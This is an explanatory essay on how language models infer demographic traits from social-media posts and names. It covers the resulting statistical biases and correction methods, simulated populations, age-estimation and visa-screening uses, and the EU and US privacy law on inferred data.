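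Higher accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. On one task, some models scored an F1 of 0.93, yet half of their conclusions were wrong. For some models, classifying the ideology of tweets was among the worst tasks, with over 65% of conclusions wrong, while detecting humour was among the safest, at 5%. The largest models did better than the smallest, but moving from an 8-billion to a 70-billion-parameter Llama cut the overall rate of wrong conclusions only from 37% to 32%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study doesn't show how much the best current ones would improve on them.

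A dishonest researcher could distort results far more. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of each prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and could reverse 68% of the real differences. They recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts before seeing results and report every combination they try.

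### Race inferred from names

None of these tests used traits that people reported about themselves. Traits inferred from names can be checked against self-reports, because some American states record voters' self-reported race in their voter files, along with party registration and age.

The older way to infer race from a name is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. It takes the racial makeup of people with a given surname from the census and adjusts it for the racial makeup of the person's neighbourhood or county. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave language models each voter's full name and county. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the race of 83.8% of 10,000 Florida voters, divided equally among four racial groups, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names.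 The difference was largest for Black voters, of whom Gemini correctly identified 82% and BISG 67%.

Most models did not match Gemini. Dasanaike tested 35 models in four states at their lowest reasoning setting, and 30 beat the basic version of BISG in every state. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version that also uses first and middle names in every state. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored below its older GPT-4o in all four states.

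BISG relies on where people live, so it labels Black and Hispanic voters as white more often in richer neighbourhoods. These differential errors make racial gaps in turnout and neighbourhood income look smaller than they are. Language models nearly halved the link between neighbourhood income and this mislabelling for Black voters in three states but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) used three language models and several older tools to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters, then compared party registration by race. In this sample, 73% of Black voters and 20% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 53 points. When they took each tool's top answer as the voter's race, the gap shrank to between 19 and 34 points.

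Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, but it labelled only half of the voters. It gave no label to 75% of Black voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. On the voters that both labelled, it was right slightly less often than pyethnicity, a smaller program trained on voter files. Across all the voters each one labelled, Haiku was right 89.3% of the time and pyethnicity 78.5%, but those figures cover different sets of voters.

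Haiku's missing labels also distorted the age gap between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the difference was 10.3 years under Haiku's labels. Most of the extra six years arose because the Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were older than other Black voters, so those who remained were younger on average than Black voters in the full sample.

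Weighting the results to match the true number of Black and white voters can't repair this, because the missing Black voters differ from those who remain. When Pipal and colleagues filled in the missing labels with pyethnicity's, the age gap was almost exactly right. But the party gap was still only about half its true size, because filling in missing labels doesn't correct the wrong ones.

Haiku's refusal rate depended on the prompt. It labelled 50% of names with the standard prompt and 31% when the prompt also included the voter's county. With one reworded prompt, it refused to label 99% of names.

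### Correcting the result with a trustworthy sample

The most reliable remedies require trustworthy labels for some of the people in the data. The simplest is to get these labels for a random sample of accounts and analyze only those, without the model's labels. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false findings to about 10%. The drawback is a wide margin of error.

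*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both sources. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, adapt it to language models as a short procedure:

1. The model labels every account.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of accounts and obtains trustworthy labels for them.
3. Within the sample, the researcher measures how far the model's figure is from the true one.
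4. The researcher subtracts that error from the model's figure for all accounts.

Suppose the news example has 10,000 users instead of 1,000, in the same proportions. The model labels 24.0% of them 65 or over. The researcher surveys a random 500 of the 10,000 and finds that 108 are 65 or over, whereas the model labelled 127 of the 500 that way. The model's figure is too high by 19 users in 500, or 3.8 percentage points, so the corrected share is 24.0 − 3.8 = 20.2%, close to the true share of 20%.

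Correcting the gap also requires the share of users who are both older and share news. This is 11.2% by the model's labels. In the sample, 61 people are in this group by the model's labels and 56 by the survey, so the model's figure is 1.0 point too high and the corrected share is 10.2%. Older users make up 20.2% of all users, so about 50.5% of them share news (10.2 / 20.2). Among all users, 42.0% share news, so 31.8% are younger and share news. Younger users make up 79.8% of all users, so 39.8% of them share news (31.8 / 79.8). The corrected gap is just under 11 points.

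The model's labels alone gave a gap of 6 points. The survey alone would have given nearly 14, because in this sample 56 of the 108 older users and 150 of the 392 younger ones happened to share news. The correction works even if errors aren't random, because it measures them together with the outcome, so it would also work, on average, for the reversed gap in the earlier table.

*Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and colleagues published in the same year, applies a similar correction to each person, so that the researcher can run an ordinary regression on the corrected values. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) define the corrected value for people outside the sample as the prediction itself. For people in the sample, they take the difference between the true label and the prediction, divide it by the chance of being sampled, and add the result to the prediction.

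A younger user whom the model labelled 65 or over has a value of 1 when the correct value is 0. If she is among the 500 people surveyed, her chance of selection was 1 in 20, so her corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) × 20 = −19. The correction is this large because she represents herself and 19 similar users whom nobody surveyed. Those 19 each keep the wrong value of 1, so the 20 values add up to 0, the correct number of older people among them.

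This method also improves the prediction before correcting it. In the sample, 86 of the 127 people labelled 65 or over really were, as were 22 of the other 373. A small statistical model trained on the sample would predict a 0.68 probability of being 65 or over for anyone with the label and 0.06 for everyone else. It could refine these predictions using other information, such as whether the person shares news. The researcher trains the model on one part of the sample and applies it to another, so that nobody's own answer affects their prediction.

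The table shows each method's estimate of the share of users aged 65 or over, with the 95% margin of error.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels for 10,000 users | 24.0% | ±0.8 points |
| Survey of 500 users | 21.6% | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20.2% | ±3.2 points |
| Design-based supervised learning | 20.7% | ±2.8 points |
| True share | 20.0% | |

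The estimate from the model's labels alone has the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one whose range excludes the true value. The corrected estimates are valid but not much more precise than the survey's. With prediction-powered inference, the 10,000 inferred labels add as much precision as surveying about 130 more people. If the model were wrong about 2% of users instead of 12%, the margin of error would shrink to about ±1.5 points.

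Differences between groups are even harder to estimate. With 500 survey answers, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about 11 points using the survey alone and 9.5 with prediction-powered inference, so a researcher would often fail to detect the gap.

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false findings, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

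Wang and Li's results were more favourable. When they kept the model's probabilities, design-based supervised learning gave smaller errors than the human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset (news sentences, online comments and reports of protests). They measured the size of the error, not whether a result was statistically significant. Two of their three models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are newer than any that Baumann and colleagues used.

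Correction doesn't always help, though. On the protest reports, the models' uncorrected labels had typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 points, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 after design-based supervised learning. The models' bias there was evidently small, and correction added more random error than the bias it removed. On the news sentences, Qwen's labels did better with correction. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell whether correction would help.

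Choosing which accounts to check can give a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. Farahat calculates that a simple random sample of 250 job postings would contain only about 18 of the remote jobs that Qwen missed. He draws separate samples from the postings labeled remote and not remote, takes more from wherever errors are likely to distort the result most, and weights each posting to account for its chance of selection.

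He also hides the outcome from the people checking the labels. When one reader could see the salaries, the relationship between that reader's "remote" labels and pay was about three times as steep as when the salaries were hidden, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

### Keeping the probabilities

If researchers record only the label, a user the model is 55% sure is a Republican gets the same entry as one it is 99% sure about. They can store the probabilities instead, but this helps only with some uses.

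Adding up people's probabilities can give better totals than counting everyone in their most likely category, which distorts the totals. In the North Carolina sample, the share of Black voters estimated from pyethnicity's probabilities was within 0.3 percentage points of the true 25%.

Weighting by probability does not correct estimates of gaps between groups. If half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, weighting counts each of them as half a member of each group. Their votes then enter both averages equally and pull the averages together. Pipal and colleagues found that weighting by probability understated the party gap by 58% to 81%, compared with 36% to 65% for top answers.

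A model's probabilities are more useful when combined with a sample of human labels. Wang and Li compared the errors from using each model's probabilities with those from using only its most probable answers. The probabilities gave smaller errors in five of the nine comparisons without human labels and in all nine with them. With human labels, they reduced the error by 3% to 21% under prediction-powered inference and by 1% to 4% under design-based supervised learning. The gain comes from doubtful cases, where a probability of 0.55 leaves less error to correct than a yes or no.

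BIRDiE, a method McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, works without any trustworthy labels from the people in the study. It jointly estimates each person's race and the link between race and the outcome. If most Black voters in the data seem to be Democrats, being a Democrat raises the estimated chance that a person with an ambiguous name is Black. With county-level BISG probabilities, BIRDiE estimated the party gap at 54 points, and the true gap was 53.

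BIRDiE assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, a person's name is unrelated to the outcome. This seems to hold roughly for party registration. When Dasanaike applied BIRDiE to turnout and neighbourhood income without including geography in the model of the outcome, it overcorrected, and the language model's plain labels gave more accurate estimates of the gaps. The assumption would probably fail for inferences from posts, because the posts that suggest a person's race or age may also show their politics.

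Random draws from a model's probabilities don't replace a correction either. Dasanaike used repeated draws to put ranges around 18 estimated racial gaps. Only five of the ranges contained the true gap, and none of the six for party registration did. The draws reflect the classifier's uncertainty about each person but not the chance that its probabilities are systematically wrong.

### What the corrections need

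Every correction that uses a trustworthy sample requires that the sample's labels be right and that its members be chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities. Farahat could meet both conditions fairly easily, because most of the evidence about a job is in the posting. Even so, about half of the postings that Qwen missed didn't mention where the work took place. Social-media accounts are harder to label correctly, because many contain no evidence of their owner's income or race, however long someone reads them.

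For most traits of social-media users, the trustworthy label is therefore the person's own answer, which is expensive to obtain. Many people decline to answer or won't share their usernames. If those who do answer post more than the rest, the model will be more accurate for them, and a correction based on their answers will be too small.

In the news example, suppose the model mislabels 10% of younger users overall but only 5% of those who answer the survey. Among 1,000 people like the respondents, it would miss 40 older users and wrongly count 40 younger ones as older. These errors would cancel, so the researcher would measure no bias and leave the estimate at 24% instead of correcting it to 20%. Researchers can weight the respondents to resemble the full set of accounts, but only on traits they know for every account, such as how often a person posts.

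Asking human raters to read the accounts avoids non-response but changes what the study measures. Pipal and colleagues had a research assistant judge the race of 300 political scientists from their public profiles. The assistant could not decide for 63 of them, and a second person who judged 75 of the 300 agreed on 87% of those with a clear answer. A study that corrects a model to match such judgments measures the gap between people who look Black and people who look white to a research assistant.

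Researchers still need a sample even when a model has tested well elsewhere. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue this in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, which concerns language models used in place of survey respondents. A model may match human answers in one study and still be systematically wrong in a related one, so they favour statistical correction with new human data when the aim is to confirm a result. The argument also applies to inferred traits, because good accuracy on Reddit users doesn't show how a model's errors relate to the outcome being studied among a different group on X.

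No correction can fix a badly defined category. Halterman and Keith simulated a study of how protests affect voting, in which peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent ones a strong negative effect. The researcher was interested in peaceful protests, but the written definition didn't mention violence, and both the human and model labels followed that definition. Design-based supervised learning then gave the wrong answer every time, and making the model more accurate only narrowed the range around that wrong answer.

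The same mistake is easy to make with "party." If the survey asks which party people are registered with, but the researcher wants to know which one they now support, the correction will only make the inferred labels match registration.

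## When a guess is recorded as a fact about a person

Statistical corrections fix averages but not the individual records behind them. A corrected estimate of how many users are 65 or over can be right even though the file still lists a 30-year-old as 65. The next person to open the file sees that age recorded just as a survey answer would be.

### How the doubt disappears

Suppose a model has to fill in four traits for Dana, the invented nurse from Buffalo, and score each answer from 0 (stated in the account) to 100 (no support), as in PoSSUM.

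| Trait | What her account shows | Model's answer | Speculation score | What the file keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "43 today" | 35–44 | 5 | 35–44 |
| Household income | Her job, but nothing about anyone else's pay | $75,000–$100,000 | 60 | $75,000–$100,000 |
| 2020 vote | One ambiguous post about egg prices | Democrat | 85 | Democrat |
| Race | Nothing | White | 95 | White |

The form has no "unknown" box, so the model writes "White" where a careful person would leave a blank. Its score does record that it had no evidence. But the researcher needs only the category for a regression, so they delete the explanations and scores and name the column "race" rather than "race guessed by GPT-4o from 20 posts". A year later, someone else merges this file with a survey in which people reported their own race. The merged file doesn't show which answers were guesses, and the second researcher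 has never seen Dana's posts.

Nobody in this chain has done anything unusual. Short column names and small files are good practice, and the first researcher may have described the method carefully in a paper that the second didn't read.

### Ten million labelled users

Researchers who simulate populations want their artificial respondents to resemble a real public. A group centred on Fudan University in Shanghai built its respondents from social-media accounts and published each stage of the process, so readers can trace how a guess based on someone's posts ends up in the simulated population.

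For *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) began with 171 million tweets from 2020. They discarded non-English posts, kept users with more than 30 posts, sampled 30 posts from each and dropped accounts with repetitive posts. That left 1,006,517 users, with no information about who they were.

The team then gave three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) a form with fixed answer choices for age, gender, race, party and ideology. The form has no "unknown" option. Its youngest age group is 18–35, so any age label for a 16-year-old is wrong, and its four race options leave out Native Americans and people of mixed race.

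To check the models, the team had them label 200 users. Five people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, using links to the users' Twitter pages. If at least two reviewers still couldn't agree, the team left the trait blank. The reviewers' average agreement was only 67%, which suggests that many of these accounts didn't contain enough information to determine the trait.

The next stage left no blanks. The team had the same models label 10,000 more users, took the majority answer for each trait and trained five small classifiers on the results, one for each trait. The classifiers then labelled the whole pool. The training data did not show whether all three models had agreed on a user or split two to one. It also had a label for every user and trait, so the classifiers learned to always give one.

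*SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added 9.2 million users of Rednote, a Chinese platform, to make a pool of about 10 million. The table shows how often the classifiers matched the test labels.

| Trait | X users | Rednote users |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Gender | 87.5% | 92.6% |
| Party | 84.9% | not labelled |
| Ideology | 81.0% | not labelled |
| Race | 77.9% | not labelled |
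| Education | not labelled | 95.4% |
| Consumption level | not labelled | 74.9% |

The test labels came from models and human readers, not from the users. The Rednote pool holds about 4.5 posts per user, which is very little evidence of someone's education. A score of 95.4% more likely means that most users have the same label, or that the classifier learned to repeat the guesses of the models that trained it.

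The check on the models is also hard to interpret. According to *SocioVerse*, seven people relabelled users without seeing the models' answers, and their labels matched the models' majority vote 95.6% of the time on X and 84.9% on Rednote. According to the earlier paper, people reviewed only the users on whom the models disagreed. If the figure for X includes users whom nobody reviewed, it counts every mistake that all three models shared as correct.

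Even if these figures are accurate, most profiles would contain at least one error. If mistakes on the five traits inferred for X users were independent, the share of users with all five right would be 0.902 × 0.875 × 0.849 × 0.810 × 0.779, or about 42%. Mistakes about party and ideology probably occur together, so the real share may be somewhat higher.

The simulation prompt includes the words "You are a real person living in", followed by the name of a state, and lists the inferred traits under the heading "Personal information". It also instructs the model not to refuse to answer. The data the team lists include no locations, so the sampling procedure apparently assigned the states. The team notes that some English posts may come from people in other countries, such as the UK, so the simulation could represent a user in Leeds as a voter in Ohio.

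The simulated electorate must also have the right mix of people. The team takes each state's totals for gender, race, age, party and ideology from the census and a national survey. It then estimates how many voters have each combination of traits using *iterative proportional fitting*, which repeatedly rescales a table until its rows and columns come close to the known totals. But this only makes the labels match those totals. Suppose a state needs 100 Black voters, and 70 of every 100 users labelled Black are Black. The simulation will appear to have the right number of Black voters, although 30 of them are not Black.

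The election results are also a weak test of the labels. *SocioVerse* predicted the winner correctly in more than 90% of states with its best models. In the battleground states, its typical error on vote share was 3 to 5 percentage points for three models. Removing users' posts from the prompts raised the error by at most 1.3 points. When the team also replaced the real population mix with a random one, the error rose to 32–39 points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing how many Republicans and Democrats to include, which the team took from the survey. The posts did help one model, Llama 3 70B, which predicted the winner correctly in 73% of battleground states with them and 53% without.

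The same pool gave less accurate results for an election that had not yet happened. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the 2020 users to forecast the vote between Trump and Harris in 15 states. They called 12 correctly but predicted that Harris would get 62% of the two-party vote in Nevada, which she lost.

By September 2026, the team was offering the pool to other researchers as a service, described in *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A researcher requests a population with certain traits in certain proportions, and the service draws people from the pools that fit best. If a trait is missing, the service borrows a value from a similar person in another pool. It then uses the known traits to generate any that are still missing. One simulated respondent could therefore combine a real user's posts, an age from a classifier, an income borrowed from an invented person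 of the same age, and a generated religion. If the age is wrong, the income and religion will be based on the wrong age.

The service has safeguards that most shared files lack. It records the source of every attribute, labels synthetic records and strips identifying details, and the team warns that rich combinations of traits could still identify someone. But its overview lists the X and Rednote accounts as "real users", and although the users are real, their ages and races are inferred. A later researcher could not tell from a source tag reading only "X pool" that a classifier had guessed the value.

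Other teams have tried to improve how such populations are built. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) extracts personas from social media and then selects a set whose overall distribution matches a real population. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, argue that existing methods have no principled way to choose traits and assign their values, and so may misrepresent the people they stand for. Their method takes the links between traits from more than 11,000 published studies of human subjects. Both methods address the mix of people, but finding errors in individual labels requires checking them against the people themselves.

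### Why most flags can be wrong

Mislabelling a user in a simulation does them no direct harm, but a wrong label can harm someone when it triggers action against them. The important measure is then precision, the share of flagged people who really have the trait.

Suppose a label has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 5%, and an organisation applies it to a million people, of whom 1,000 have the trait.

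| | Have the trait | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a model labels a million people for a trait that 1,000 of them have, and it is 95% accurate both for people with the trait and for people without it. It would flag 50,900 people, but only 950 of them, fewer than 2%, would have the trait. Most flags would be false alarms because so few people have the trait. Even if the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, about half the flags would still be wrong.

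A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. A second test with the same error rates but independent mistakes would leave about 900 correct flags and 2,500 wrong ones. A second model that reads the same posts is not independent, because one sarcastic remark can mislead both.

False alarms make up a smaller share of the flags when the trait is more common. If 50,000 of the million people had it, the same label would flag 47,500 of them and 47,500 others, so half the flags would be right.

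In any field, a large count of rare cases can shrink sharply when it is checked. Tim Cushing, a harsh critic of the Trump administration, wrote on Techdirt in September 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had claimed to find 16,000 illegal voters in Nevada and later admitted to fewer than 200. If both figures count the same thing, fewer than one in 80 of the claimed cases were real. The DHS claim did not come from social-media posts.

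### Platforms that estimate age

Children who want an adult account can enter a false birthday, so an age estimated from a user's activity may be more accurate than the one they report. Social networks also face growing legal pressure to identify children. Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for children, and a federal court in San Jose declined in August 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick, who opposes the law, wrote on Techdirt that it lets the state's attorney general decide how sites must determine who is a child.

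Meta has gone furthest in letting such estimates override a user's stated age. In 2021, it described training its system on clues such as birthday messages that mention an age ("Happy 21st Bday!"). In 2025, Instagram began testing automatic placement of accounts that appear to belong to teenagers into "Teen Accounts" in the United States, even if the listed birthday is an adult's. The restrictions on these accounts include a private profile and limits on who can send messages. Holt (2026), in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*, reported in November that the company was extending the technology and would also use it more on Facebook and Threads.

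YouTube announced a similar system for the United States in July 2025. It uses the videos people search for, the categories they watch and the age of the account. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building age prediction for ChatGPT, and that it would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure. In August 2026, it launched a separate version for 13-to-17-year-olds. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) describes this version as having stronger protections around self-harm and sexual content.

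Accuracy figures from research on post histories don't apply to these systems, because a platform also has data on what people watch, whom they know and when they log in. An outsider would need a system's recall and false-positive rate near the cutoff age to judge it, because an overall accuracy figure combines hard cases, such as telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, with much easier ones, such as telling a 15-year-old from a 50-year-old.

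The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the flags' accuracy. In the last example above, half of the 95,000 flagged accounts belong to adults. If one in five of those adults appeals and wins, the platform will overturn 9,500 flags, or 10%, and the system will look 90% accurate even though only half its flags are right.

A platform can reduce these errors by flagging only the clearest cases. If a stricter threshold caught 60% of the 50,000 teenagers and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the adults, it would flag 30,000 teenagers and 4,750 adults, so 86% of the flags would be correct. It would also leave 20,000 teenagers on adult settings. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each mistake does, and a company that risks fines for missing children has little reason to consider the inconvenience to adults.

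An adult misjudged as a minor usually has to supply proof of age. On YouTube, that can be a government ID or a credit card. Instagram has accepted a video selfie, from which the British company Yoti estimates the person's age. Ruchica S, in *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?*, describes the proof Instagram has accepted and notes that parts of the process remain unclear for users in India.

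Appealing with a selfie replaces one age estimate with another. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial age estimation in 2024, the best system was off by about three years on average on visa photographs. That is accurate enough to show that a 40-year-old is an adult, but not a 19-year-old, who is also the adult most likely to need the appeal. An identity document settles the question, but the user has to give the platform a record more sensitive than the estimate being corrected.

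### Screening visa applicants

The United States reviews social media for many visas and immigration benefits, and officials openly treat opinions they infer from posts as grounds for decisions. In June 2025, the State Department announced that it would examine the online presence of all applicants for student and exchange visas and told them to make their profiles public. It extended the policy to H-1B skilled workers that December. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) announced in April 2025 that it would treat antisemitic activity on social media as grounds for refusing immigration benefits, and in August it added anti-American activity.

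Less is certain about how far the reviews extend and what officers look for. In June 2025, news outlets that had obtained a State Department cable reported that the department had told officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture or institutions, and that officers could treat a hidden or limited online presence as an attempt to evade scrutiny. In August 2026, the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported an internal memorandum that extended the checks to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals. According to an IANS news agency story on Prokerala, *US defends wider social media visa checks*, the department defended its screening but neither confirmed nor denied the memorandum.

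In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to find foreigners who appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. That October, three labour unions represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. According to EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025), the complaint alleges that officials used AI and other automated technologies to monitor noncitizens' lawful speech. It also alleges that the programme has frightened both citizens and noncitizens into silence and made it harder for the unions to associate with their members.

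On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, as EFF (2026) reported. His ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. Neither the ruling nor the department's public statements make clear whether a language model or an officer decides what a post means, or how often either gets it wrong.

A 2017 review by DHS's inspector general does describe errors in early pilots of social-media screening. In one pilot, a tool that searched for applicants' accounts sometimes found accounts that belonged to other people, so officers had to check the results by hand. USCIS concluded that manual review worked better. The inspector general also found that USCIS had set no benchmark for how accurate the matches had to be, so it couldn't say what would count as success.

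That technology is now ten years old, and current tools are probably much better at finding the right account. But matching is a separate source of error from inferring opinions. If a tool attaches a stranger's account to an applicant, the record will be false even if the tool interprets the posts perfectly. Common names, old usernames and shared accounts make this more likely.

Opinions are harder to infer than age or sex, because people's posts often differ from the views they give in a survey. Applicants also come from many countries and write in many languages, while most published accuracy tests cover Americans writing in English. The people officials want to find are presumably a small fraction of all applicants, so nearly all flags could be wrong.

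The case for automation is that officers can't read every account closely. A tool that sorted a million applicants and sent 50,900 to an officer would spare the officer about 95% of the reading and miss only 50 of the 1,000 people sought. This works if the officer treats the flag only as a reason to read the posts afresh. Recording "hostile to the United States" in the file as a finding works badly, because an officer who has already seen the conclusion may find support for it, as human judges sometimes did in the *GraphProfiler* test.

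### Inferred traits in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including guesses. Article 4 defines *profiling* as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as economic situation, interests, behaviour or location. Using a language model to infer someone's income bracket from their posts fits that definition.

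Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. EU regulators' guidelines on profiling, finalised in 2018, apply that right to the output of profiling as well as to the data used to produce it.

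The guidelines also give the example of a doctor's computer that places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops the disease, because it states only a likelihood. By the same reasoning, "80% likely to be White, judging from where she lives and works" could be an accurate record about a Black nurse, but shortening it to "White" would make it false.

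Article 9 gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Age, sex, income and location are not on the list. Organisations may process special-category data only under one of a few exceptions, such as explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice decided in August 2022 that this protection extends to traits that someone can work out from other data (*Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, C-184/20). Lithuania required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation.

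The court read both "revealing" and "concerning" in Article 9 broadly, although the commission's lawyers could point to a difference between them. The article protects data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and the law firm Wiggin explains that "revealing" fits indirect deduction more naturally. The court's test, quoted in *A view from Brussels* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers data that can reveal sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation" of comparison or deduction.

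According to *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, the ruling covers any data that could indirectly reveal race, religion, politics or health. On that reading, an inferred party label is clearly special category data. The post history it came from may be too, since a model can deduce a party even from comments about religion or science. If so, the rule would cover almost every social-media account, and it is hard to see how a platform could fully comply.

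In C-252/21, a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A researcher therefore can't avoid the prohibition by pointing out that the model is often wrong.

One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It plausibly covers a tweet announcing that its writer is a Republican. It fits less well when a model infers the party of someone who has tweeted only about abortion and taxes, because that person hasn't published their party. A later ruling, C-446/21 from October 2024, points the same way. Maximilian Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held that this did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.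 The article on Mondaq also stresses that, under the ruling, a social network can't use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type.

Another exception allows scientific research under a national or EU law that provides safeguards. A university team that infers people's race or political party could rely on it where such a law exists, but a company selling the resulting profiles probably could not.

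Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely only on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's score itself counts as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it to decide how to treat someone. A firm that sells inferred labels therefore can't automatically avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to a customer.

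### Inferred traits in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a person's rights depend on who holds the label and where the person lives. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the most explicit, defining personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, attitudes or behaviour. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that consumers may ask to see such inferences even if the business drew them from public information. Since 2023, Californians have also had a right to correct inaccurate information. Minnesota's privacy law, which took effect in July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that led to certain important decisions about them and learn why the profiling produced that result.

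These laws apply to businesses above a certain size and not to the federal government. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal agencies. It lets people see many of the records about them and request changes, and it restricts records of how they exercise their freedom of speech, except for authorised law enforcement. But it protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover a student on a visa or an applicant abroad.

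Visa applicants abroad have very little recourse. Visa records are confidential by law, and US courts rarely review a consular officer's refusal. Someone refused a visa because of a stranger's posts might never learn of the mistake. This is one reason the unions' lawsuit matters, since it is based on the constitutional protection of speech and brought on behalf of people already in the country.

As a result, American law gives people the strongest rights over the uses with the mildest consequences. A Californian can ask an advertising company what it has guessed about her, but a visa applicant generally can't ask the government the same question.

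### Recording a guess as a guess

The simplest safeguard is to keep in the record what the model knew when it made the guess. The UK's data-protection regulator gives this advice for AI in general. It tells organisations to mark inferences as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, and to record where the data came from and which system produced them. For two of Dana's traits, such a record might look like this:

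| Field | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 35–44 | Unknown |
| Evidence | Birthday post, "43 today" | None |
| How the value arose | Inferred from a direct statement | Not inferred |
| Speculation score | 5 | Not applicable |
| Model and date | GPT-4o, May 2024 version; read in October 2024 | The same |
| Check again | Two years after the post, when she turns 45 | If she posts something relevant |

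The evidence field lets a person check the answer without reading the whole account, the date shows when a correct label will go out of date, and allowing "unknown" keeps the model from inventing a race for the account's owner. If a statistical method needs a value in every cell, the researcher can add one later in a separate column, labeled as an estimate from census data.

Storing quotations as evidence makes a label easier to check but the file harder to anonymise, because a quotation can lead anyone with a search engine back to Dana's account. Keeping the evidence in a restricted file, separate from the labels, would reduce that risk.

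Confidence scores also need testing before anyone relies on them, because models are sometimes most confident about people who don't fit the stereotype. A platform or agency that accepts confident labels without review could therefore miss the people it is most likely to misjudge.

An answer of "unknown" can also affect how people are treated. A company that treats users of uncertain age as children restricts some adults, and an officer who treats an empty account as evasive counts missing evidence against the applicant. The rules for handling unknowns therefore need as much scrutiny as the model.

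The hardest problem is that later users who want a simple table will delete the columns containing the evidence and the confidence scores, just as the first researcher did. One remedy is to put the warning in the column's name, as in "race_inferred". Another is to release several versions of the file, with uncertain values drawn at random from the model's probabilities. If a model gives someone an 80% chance of being White, she would be recorded as White in about eight versions out of ten, and a researcher could check whether a result changed across versions. This would not reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

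Someone who is locked out of an account or refused a visa needs to learn that a model made the inference, see the posts behind it and reach a person who can change the outcome. A government could require an officer to confirm that the account belongs to the applicant and read the posts in context before a flag counts as evidence. It could also have officers review a random sample of people the tool did not flag, without telling them which cases those were. Comparing the two groups would show how often officers agree with a flag merely because it is there, and the sample would also give an estimate of how many people the tool misses.
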